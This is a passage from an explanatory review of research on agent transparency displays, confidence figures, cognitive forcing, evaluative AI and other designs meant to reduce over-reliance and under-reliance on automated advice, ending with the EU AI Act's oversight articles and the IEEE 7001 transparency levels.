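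The three lines on the ship's screen leave out what the system has detected. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) put this information in a separate layer in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*. If the screen marks every vessel the system has detected, an officer who looks out of the window can notice that a small fishing boat is missing from the screen. The reasoning line would not reveal the omission, because the system can't reason about a boat it hasn't detected.

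Chen and colleagues predicted that transparency in displays like this would not necessarily increase trust, since people should trust an unreliable system less once they can see that it is unreliable. They also predicted that more information would mean more work for the operator.

### Does it help people accept right plans and reject wrong ones?

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the model. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second, which was sometimes the better one. Every participant used all three displays. One showed only the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed the agent's uncertainty, for instance about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

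Mercado and colleagues reported that adding the reasoning increased correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty increased them by a further 2% and 14%. The increases in the second step are percentage points, since Bhaskara reports that correct use rose from 87% to 89% and correct rejection from 67% to 81%. Those in the first step could be relative increases, which would be smaller in absolute terms, but the results below assume that they are also percentage points.

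| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 45% | 31 |
| With reasoning | 87% | 33% | 54 |
| With reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 70 |

The uncertainty display more than doubled discernment, a far larger gain than most experiments on explanations have found. It barely changed how often people accepted correct recommendations, but it made them much more likely to reject wrong ones.

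One reason for this success is that the agent always gave accurate supporting information, even when it recommended the wrong plan. Participants who saw a wrong recommendation therefore also saw true facts that could count against it. They had also received messages about the mission from other sources, so they could compare the agent's reasons with those messages.

Later experiments with similar tasks have had less favourable results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore and colleagues separated transparency from confidence. They had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a recommender that was right 75% of the time. The more transparent display showed how the recommender had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

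Students with this display accepted more of the right advice, and their discernment improved. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, although the display contained the information they needed to do so. If the recommender had overlooked the rain, for example, the map showed the rain symbol but the graph of the recommender's calculations did not. In two earlier experiments by members of the same group, transparency also made people more willing to agree. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

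Adding detail to an explanation can also undo its benefit. In a 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, an agent suggested route changes to people guiding a convoy. When the agent gave its reason, such as a report of dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When it also said how old the report was, such as one hour, the improvement disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the added detail had created ambiguity. This is plausible, because someone told that a fog report is an hour old still doesn't know whether the fog has lifted.

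In a route-planning experiment by the same group a year earlier, participants used more fuel when the display also showed the predicted consequences of each route than when it showed only the agent's reasoning. Their battery use did not differ. Both experiments support showing the agent's reasons, but they are also a reason to test each further item before adding it.

### Do operators understand more?

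A display can also help by keeping the supervisor aware of the situation before they need to make a decision. Researchers usually measure this awareness by pausing a simulation and asking the supervisor questions about it.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports a US Army study that did not find the improvement the researchers had predicted. Forty-five students monitored a simulated robotic vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. One group of 15 saw coloured icons for the state of the vehicle's battery and other resources. A second group also saw zones on the map where the vehicle might meet shelling, jammed communications or difficult ground. The third group saw all of this, plus the predicted state of the resources at the end of the route and which zones were uncertain.

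On the four questions used to compare all three groups, the average scores were 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%. The groups differed significantly when all four questions were tested together (p = 0.014), but no two displays differed significantly on any single question. The second and third groups did not differ significantly even on the combined test (p = 0.98).

The questions covered which resources were green, which hazard the vehicle had last passed through and why its resources had fallen, but not what would happen next, so they were a poor test of the third display's value. Boyce and colleagues regarded the study as a pilot because the groups were so small.

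The students' comments give a better reason to doubt the fullest display. When asked which parts of the screen they had used or found useful, 11 of the 15 in the second group mentioned the zones. In the third group, which saw the most information, only three mentioned the zones, while most (12) mentioned the basic status icons, the simplest part of the display. Nobody mentioned the predictions or the marks for uncertainty.

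Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction*, also found no benefit for situation awareness. This is weak confirmation because the paper has the same four authors as the Army report and may describe the same data. In a 2016 experiment with a similar vehicle, Selkowitz and colleagues also asked what would happen next. According to Bhaskara, a display with predicted outcomes improved answers to that question and to questions about the vehicle's reasoning. When uncertainty was added to that display, scores were no longer significantly higher than with the simpler displays.

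Professionals have done better than students in at least one experiment. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret the decisions of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, on displays with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but transparency cancelled this effect.

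However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. The researchers advise caution in using this design for time-critical tasks. An extra half-minute of reading would be acceptable on the invented cargo ship, with 12 minutes to a collision, but not in a car whose driver must take over within seconds.

Tests of this kind are also somewhat circular, because a display that shows the system's reasoning makes questions about that reasoning easier to answer. Boyce and colleagues recognised this and excluded from the comparison several questions that the students with the simplest display could not have answered. The navigators' task was to interpret information, so their results show that they understood the system better, but not that they would have taken over from it sooner or more safely.

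In another maritime experiment, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*) found that layers of extra information did not uniformly improve situation awareness. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate events, but they also tended towards passive decision-making. An officer who reads a convincing account of why the ship is turning may feel less need to work out the situation for herself.

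### What the reviews conclude

Three reviews have collected experiments on transparent displays. Bhaskara's, the earliest, covers five studies by US researchers, including the one by Mercado and colleagues. She found that showing an agent's reasoning usually improved performance, but the display with the most information was not always the best. The results for trust and ease of use were inconsistent. Showing uncertainty increased trust in one study but not in another.

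In a later review of 17 experiments, part of van de Merwe's doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. They did not draw the same conclusion for people who only monitored the agent, such as the students in the US Army study.

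Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2022. The National Academies committee reports that they found significant support for the idea that transparency reduces the harm done when a supervisor is out of the loop.

The three favourable reviews probably share many of the same experiments, so they are weaker evidence than three independent reviews would be. The committee also found that studies differed widely in what they put on the "transparent" display. One may have shown the reasons for a route and another a forecast of fuel use. The average result across such studies supports transparency in general, but a designer can't use it to decide which items to include.

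### Does more information mean more work?

Most of the experiments found that extra information did not increase workload, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to. Mercado and colleagues measured no increase in workload or response time, though they noted that both had gone up in earlier research. The US Army study found no significant difference either. In the 2024 experiment with 131 students, the transparent display lowered perceived workload and sped up correct decisions.

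A good display can save effort by doing a calculation that the operator would otherwise do in her head. The ship's officer could work out how far behind the ferry the ship will pass, but reading "1.2 miles" is easier. But in the US Army study, workload may have stayed level because students ignored the extra information. Researchers usually measure workload with questionnaires about how hard people worked, which can't distinguish a display that saves effort from one that nobody reads.

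Some displays do increase the operator's workload. Drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study reported more effort when the dashboard showed the beating heart. In Wright and colleagues' route-planning experiment that measured fuel use, people spent longer at each checkpoint when they saw the agent's reasoning. In the 2024 experiment, students found a mission more demanding when the recommender marked its advice as less certain. The extra effort may be worthwhile if it goes into checking advice that is more likely to be wrong, and that depends on how accurate the uncertainty figure is.

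### What makes a confidence figure useful?

A confidence figure is a system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. It must be calibrated, meaning that advice marked 90% is right nine times in ten. A developer can check this by grouping past cases by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

The AI's confidence figure has to be lower for the kinds of case it handles badly, so that the user knows which ones to decide alone. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right in 90% of cases could put "90%" on every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the user couldn't tell from that figure which answers to doubt.

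The user also has to see the figure before the decision, while they can still act on it. In an emergency, they need it early enough to prepare, as the drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study did when they looked up at the road before the alarm sounded.

A figure can meet all of these conditions and still be of little use. In the 2024 experiment, the recommender marked half of its advice as "highly confident" and half as "somewhat confident". The experimenters told students that these labels meant the advice was right 90% and 60% of the time, which was accurate. The labels still had no net benefit, because the lower one made students reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, without helping them tell the two apart.

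This result is partly a matter of arithmetic, because advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following unless the user can do better alone. Suppose a student would be right 70% of the time without help (an invented figure). This student would be right 80% of the time by following only the "highly confident" advice, compared with 75% by following all of it. A student who would be right 55% of the time alone should follow all the advice, so the label shouldn't change any of their decisions.

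*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* discusses a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter that had a better outcome. Pilots used an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Its advice was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence but only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Pilots who could see its current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. Some of them rejected all low-confidence advice. If there are two possible answers and half the advice is low-confidence, this rule raises accuracy from 57% to 82%. A confidence figure is therefore most useful when it sometimes falls low enough that the user should act differently.

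It also helps to tell the operator what is uncertain. The National Academies committee distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty, which on the ship might correspond to whether the radar echo is real, whether it is a ferry, whether it will slow down and whether the turn will avoid it. The officer can't tell from an overall confidence of 80% whether to pick up her binoculars or radio the ferry. Mercado and colleagues' display showed what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog, and participants rejected far more wrong plans. The labels in the 2024 experiment gave only an overall degree of confidence and had no net benefit. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

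*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another display for unmanned vehicles, reported that showing uncertainty appeared to make the display less usable, even though people performed better with it. A developer who relied on a satisfaction survey might therefore have removed information that helped operators.

People also misread probabilities, especially very high and very low ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but the odds of success go from 19:1 to 99:1. The risk of failure falls to a fifth of what it was. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and pictures instead of single numbers, which on the ship could mean shading the area where the ferry may be in nine minutes. They cite a 2013 study of air traffic control by Bass and colleagues, in which graphics showing the uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better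 than a single probability.

Their advice to present outcomes to military users as chances of success instead of failure is more doubtful. It rests on research showing that people take greater risks when they think in terms of losses. But an officer responsible for a ship should probably see both figures, such as a 99% chance of passing safely and a 1% chance of not doing so.

### Do the results carry over to learned systems?

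Most participants in these experiments were students working on a simplified task, often with nothing else to attend to. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that studies with experts in more realistic settings, such as nuclear power plant control, have generally also found better performance with transparency, so this limitation may matter less than it seems.

The agents in these experiments are a bigger problem, because the experimenters knew how these would behave. Mercado and colleagues could guarantee that the agent's supporting information was true. Tatasciore and colleagues chose which factor the recommender would overlook and made the display reveal it. They also set how often each confidence label would be right. The developer of a learned system can't guarantee any of this. The National Academies committee asks for research on how people can recognise that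 an AI is near its limits, particularly when the AI cannot detect this.

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) extends the three-level approach to machine learning, including models that nobody can read. It lists what a user needs to know about such a model, but that information may not be available, and its availability differs greatly between the levels.

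Level 1 should carry over best to learned systems, because ordinary software can display a system's planned course, speed and list of detected vessels, however obscure the model that produced them. For level 2, the developer may have only an approximate explanation, which can misstate what the model relied on. An operator who can check that explanation against the facts of the case, as Mercado and colleagues' participants could, may then reject a correct answer because the explanation is wrong.

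Level 3 is the most fragile, because the prediction and its uncertainty estimate may come from the same model and fail together. Suppose a collision-avoidance system learned mostly from clear weather and its confidence figure is well calibrated there (the numbers here are invented). In fog it is right only 60% of the time but still displays 90% confidence. An officer who would be right 80% of the time alone would reasonably follow the system, which would double her error rate from 20% to 40%. If the screen had shown no confidence figure, the fog might have prompted her to check.

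## Which designs besides explanations prevent misplaced reliance?

A display or an explanation helps only if its information is right and the user takes it in. Other designs change when people see advice, what form it takes, or which decisions reach a person. Many of these designs reduce over-reliance, but a blunt warning not to trust the system would do that too. To improve on such a warning, a design has to raise discernment, which means reducing acceptance of wrong outputs more than acceptance of right ones.

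### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing interventions interrupt a quick decision and make the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 members of the public in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI offered suggestions for both steps and identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

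In one forcing design, people decided first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the advice and an explanation straight away. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove. The bottom row is an estimate from the other published averages.

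| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | – | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing raised discernment from about 8 points to about 19, so it did more than make people sceptical. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so a small loss on the right ones nearly cancelled a large gain on the wrong ones. Even with forcing, people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who worked without the AI. On the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

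The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first. Another experiment suggests that deciding first can achieve little by itself. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, always deciding alone before they saw the AI's answer. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer about as often, in 200 of 481 cases (42%).

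Chen, Luo and Sra also tried prompting people to reflect, either with AI-generated questions or by asking about their own confidence. Neither significantly improved accuracy. But with only 18 people per design, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can make experts too attached to their own answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of the advice, even though the AI was more accurate. A hospital that has its doctors decide first to prevent over-reliance should also count the correct suggestions they reject.

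### Evidence for and against each option

Cognitive forcing delays a recommendation or puts it behind a button, but the user still ends up judging the system's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed leaving the recommendation out. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person chooses which options to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against each.

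His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking the three. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, selects it and sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma. An ordinary explanation would have given reasons for one diagnosis and little evidence for the others.

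Miller bases his argument on how good decision-makers work. He cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that helps people test their own guess would support this habit, whereas a recommendation gives them somebody else's guess to fixate on.

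Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a statistical measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature given this option) / P(feature given the other options)].

Suppose 60% of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 20% of other houses (invented figures). The ratio of these percentages is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so good construction supports a high price. If only 10% of expensive houses are very old, compared with 40% of other houses, the ratio is 0.25 and its logarithm is negative, so being very old counts against a high price.

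One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. Since two of the groups had no recommendation to accept, the table shows how often people's choices matched the model's.

| What participants saw | Matched right predictions | Matched wrong predictions | Discernment (points) |
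|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 |
| Evidence about all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 |

Hiding the prediction lowered agreement with both right and wrong predictions. People in that group often couldn't tell which price the evidence was about, so they ignored it and relied on what they knew about houses. Evidence about all three prices lowered agreement with wrong predictions just as much but preserved most of the agreement with right ones. It also let people see when two prices had almost equal support. People shown this evidence took no longer than the other groups.

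Whether this helps in practice depends on how accurate the model is. In the experiment, half of its predictions were wrong. If people in ordinary use agreed with right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the experiment, the full evidence would lead to more appropriate reliance than the plain recommendation only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, appropriate reliance would be about 77% with the plain recommendation and 73% with the full evidence. People would probably behave differently with a better model, but the calculation shows why a design that improves reliance in an experiment where the model is often wrong may reduce it in a hospital.

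Evaluative AI does not protect users from misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence on the screen pointed to a medium price, and the evidence against a high price was strong. Every participant who saw this evidence in a follow-up experiment chose medium, but the correct answer was high. The design would offer little protection against algorithmic bias for the same reason. If a model has learned that graduates of women's colleges repay loans less often, the college will appear on the screen as evidence against the applicant.

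The method also requires more effort from people. Miller accepts that it will probably not reduce mental effort and that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends it for infrequent, high-stakes decisions where the person has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

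### Putting the documents on the screen

Weights of evidence still come from the model, but users can independently judge a document that the model has read. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

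Some participants also saw the model's reasons for its verdict, others saw an account of why it was more or less certain, and a third group got no explanation. Neither explanation detectably changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Across the groups, people used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a difference, or discernment, of nearly 38 points. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictitious model Theta, links to sources produced a discernment of about 5 points.

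Warren and colleagues' participants also read far more than Theta's users, most of whom had never followed a link. Among the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The documents were on the same screen as the verdict, so participants could check them with one click without leaving the task. Explanations partly replaced reading. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

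But every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much of the 38 points was due to them. The choice on offer also made rejection easy, because participants could pick "do more research" without having to do the research or settle on an answer. Warren and colleagues had introduced this choice after a pilot that asked people to answer just true or false. People in the pilot read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, which suggests that they could often have answered the question from the documents alone.

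The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, so some participants judged credibility by the presence of statistics instead. A false document full of figures might therefore have convinced them. Participants who relied most on the documents tended to trust the AI less, while those who relied on its explanations tended to trust it more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment and takes its trust scores from it, so the two do not count as separate evidence.

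### Adjusting the advice to the user's trust

All of these designs treat every user alike, although at a given moment one may trust the AI too much and another too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to correct both problems. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictitious patients. Each person first decided alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, decided again and then learned the right answer. After every question, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

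Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both over-reliance and under-reliance. When doctors disagreed with the AI at first, they then accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive version added reasons in favour of its answer when the latest rating was 4 or below, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when the rating was 9 or 10. In a test with a real language model (Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024), 30 people used the adaptive version on science questions and 30 used a plain one. The figures cover only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed.

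| Moments of low or high trust | Plain version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions, low and high trust together | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Across all these moments, discernment rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points. The adaptive version reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, whereas showing the full evidence in Le and colleagues' experiment reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance compared with a plain recommendation. Timing seems to matter, because the same explanations helped less when people saw them with every answer, and supporting explanations shown with every answer even made the doctors less accurate.

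Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In another of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, a ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, even though it gave people no new information. Showing distrustful users a false message that the AI was thinking did not help.

The practical difficulty is finding out how much a user trusts the system. Few people at work would rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of inferring trust from behaviour, using information such as the AI's recent accuracy, but none reliably identified moments of low or high trust. Their participants also learned the right answer straight after each decision, which people at work seldom do.

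High trust can be warranted when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and giving the user reasons to doubt it may then do harm. A better trigger for showing those reasons would compare the user's trust with the AI's accuracy on that kind of case. Because the method chooses reasons by the effect they will have on the user, a company could also use it to get people to accept more of its product's output. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

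### Will people put up with being slowed down?

Designs that make people think may fail because people dislike them or find ways around them. When Miller asked an audience whether they would prefer a friend who announces an answer and defends it or one who comments on their own ideas, only three of more than 100 people chose the first. But the question was hypothetical and took no effort to answer, so the result doesn't show that people would accept designs that require effort.

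Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ones with immediate explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. They were paid for about 15 minutes of work, whereas an employee who handles 200 cases a day would spend an hour and 40 minutes of the day waiting if each case came with a 30-second delay.

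People can also easily bypass these designs by entering any answer when they must give one before seeing the advice. If they must click to see the advice, they will soon do so without thinking. The employer would then record decisions as independent when they were not.

The benefit may also vary between people. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoyed demanding thought. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing reduced the share who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Yet the group that benefited more liked forcing less than immediate explanations, while the other group had no clear preference.

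This objection is strong against slowing down every decision, but weaker against Buçinca and colleagues' suggestion of slowing down a few well-chosen ones. If the employee had to wait in only one case in ten, the delays would add up to ten minutes a day. However, somebody would have to choose the cases, and the obvious way is to use the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, which can be wrong. Making the check quicker avoids this problem. Warren and colleagues' participants read the documents without being forced to, probably because it took so little effort.

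### Letting people experience failures in training

A person who works with a reliable system may never see it fail. Trainers can stage failures so that the person's first experience of one has no serious consequences.

In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and advised what to do about them. Participants who had met wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others. But checking was still incomplete, and the people who accepted wrong advice tended to be those who checked least.

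In one of the trials that Sánchez reviews, a 20-hour course in AI literacy did not protect physicians from planted errors. In Kunze and colleagues' study, a general warning alone did not make drivers watch the road more closely in fog. The tasks in these experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that trainers should let people practise on specific failures rather than only tell them that failures happen.

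The training works against over-reliance. It could also help people recover from a breakdown, because someone who has seen a fault before can diagnose it faster. More checking helps people tell good advice from bad only if the check can show which advice is wrong. Without such a check, seeing failures may just make people avoid the system, as it did in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments. A sensible training course would mix failures with successes in realistic proportions and show what the failures have in common. It would take up working time and need repeating after updates, and it couldn't cover failures that the trainers don't know about.

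### Handing over uncertain cases

A system can withhold advice when it is uncertain, instead of giving the advice and marking it as uncertain. It decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person without a recommendation, so the person has no wrong advice to accept on those cases.

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments with simulated assistants can be used to estimate the gain from having an assistant hand over questions when its confidence is low. People working alone answered 67% of the science questions correctly. One assistant's confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 95% and matched how often it was right. If that assistant had answered alone whenever its confidence was at least 67% and left the other 38% of questions to people, the combined accuracy would have been about 76%, compared with about 73% for the assistant alone.

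With a second, overconfident assistant, the same rule would have given about 69%, barely better than people working alone, because the assistant would have kept many questions it should have handed over. These figures are calculations, not test results, and they assume that people do as well on the questions handed to them as on the others. That was true in the simulation, where the assistants' confidence was unrelated to how hard a question was. But in real work, cases that are difficult for an AI are often difficult for people too.

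When a system hands uncertain cases to people, the problem of reliance moves from the user to the developer, who must set the threshold and verify the confidence figures. Nobody reviews the cases the system keeps, so its confident mistakes go unnoticed. If those mistakes fall mostly on one group, this design can hide algorithmic bias more completely than a system supervised by people would. The developer can limit this by also sending people a random sample of confident cases. Reviewing two in every hundred would reveal a high error rate over time, but finding a small gap between groups might take years.

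The person's work becomes a series of hard cases, with few easy ones to help them keep a sense of what is normal. They also need time to take over each case, and a car travelling at 100 km/h allows much less of it than a loan application that can wait until the next morning.

### Reaching a safe state without help

When a person has too little time to take over, the system can put itself into a safe state, in which it does no harm while it waits for help. A car can stop, and an industrial process can shut down. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but it can switch off a faulty function and leave the pilots with controls they know. The 737 MAX might have done this if MCAS had compared two sensors.

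A safe state addresses only the hazard of late recovery. It doesn't improve the supervisor's discernment, but because it works without their judgement, it can help in the last second of an emergency. In the Tempe crash, only automatic braking could still have softened the impact at that point.

Stopping at every warning signal leads to unnecessary stops, which can themselves be dangerous. Suppose a sudden stop on a busy road causes a crash once in 10,000 times (the figures are invented). If a warning signal precedes a collision once in 500 times, stopping at every signal prevents 20 crashes for each one it causes, assuming a stop always prevents the collision. If the signal precedes a collision only once in 20,000 times, stopping causes two crashes for each one it prevents. Uber's engineers faced a similar trade-off when they decided not to let their software brake hard before an imminent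 collision.

The system also has to detect when it can't operate safely. A rule that compares two sensors can detect a disagreement between them, but not an object that both have missed. Supervisors who know that the car will stop itself may also watch less, so the safe state has to work in the situations where they rely on it.

### Building automation from small functions

Another proposal is to build automation from small functions that people can understand, so that there is less to explain. Each function has one task, stated limits and its own switch. On a ship, one function might hold the course, another keep a minimum distance from other vessels, and a third propose a turn for the officer to approve. An officer who distrusts the distance-keeping function in fog can switch it off and keep using the others.

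The evidence for dividing automation into small functions is indirect. In the simulated plants that Lee and See describe, operators who had seen one controller fail still trusted the others, so they judged each function separately. Endsley's results on levels of automation also support small functions, because people recovered most slowly when they could hand the machine a long series of tasks in advance. If these findings generalize, small functions should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, and speed up recovery by making faults easier to locate.

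Small functions can still combine in ways that nobody expects. Ten functions form 45 pairs that might interfere, and 30 form 435. MCAS was a small function with a simple rule. Dividing the work into understandable parts would not have saved the Lion Air crew unless they had also known about MCAS and been able to see it acting.

The approach suits control tasks that engineers can divide up in advance. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the model's ability to summarise a contract doesn't come from separate parts that a person could inspect or switch off. A developer can still divide the work around the model, for example by having one step find the relevant clauses and another compare them with a checklist. A lawyer could then check the clauses before reading the conclusion. However, developers would have more steps to build and supervise, and the system would probably perform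 somewhat worse on tasks that don't divide neatly.

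## What do laws and standards require, and does the evidence support them?

Many of the displays, explanations and safeguards that researchers have tested are optional for developers, but laws and standards are making some of them compulsory. Most of these rules require developers to provide information or a particular feature, and a developer can comply without users making better decisions. A rule could instead require a test of the person and the system working together, which would measure those decisions directly.

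### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and safety components of certain products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

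*Article 13* of the amended Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also cover its performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate" and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. These qualifications give providers some discretion. If a system has no function for explaining its outputs, its provider may have nothing to report about explainability.

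*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. The article doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct outputs, and it doesn't specify a test of how well overseers decide.

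For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the article requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of correct matches and 30% of wrong ones (invented figures). If they judge independently, both will accept 81% of the correct matches and 9% of the wrong ones, which raises discernment from 60 to 72 points. The gain is smaller if the same resemblance misleads both of them. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

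### When the rules apply

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates. The legislators' reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

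Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and new copies of the same model are treated as already on the market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private bank could therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system for years without instructions that meet Article 13.

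Separate sector laws cover aircraft, cars and ships' equipment, and the AI Act mostly doesn't apply to them directly. Those laws are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements eventually. In July 2026 the legislators moved machinery into the same category, and equivalent rules are due to apply by August 2028.

### A standard with levels of transparency

The engineers' association IEEE has tried to define transparency in a way that an assessor can check. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft of the standard now called IEEE 7001, which they helped to write. It covers autonomous systems from robots to loan software, and sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The table summarises the levels for two of these audiences, as applied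 to robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual, or a simulation | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
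| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

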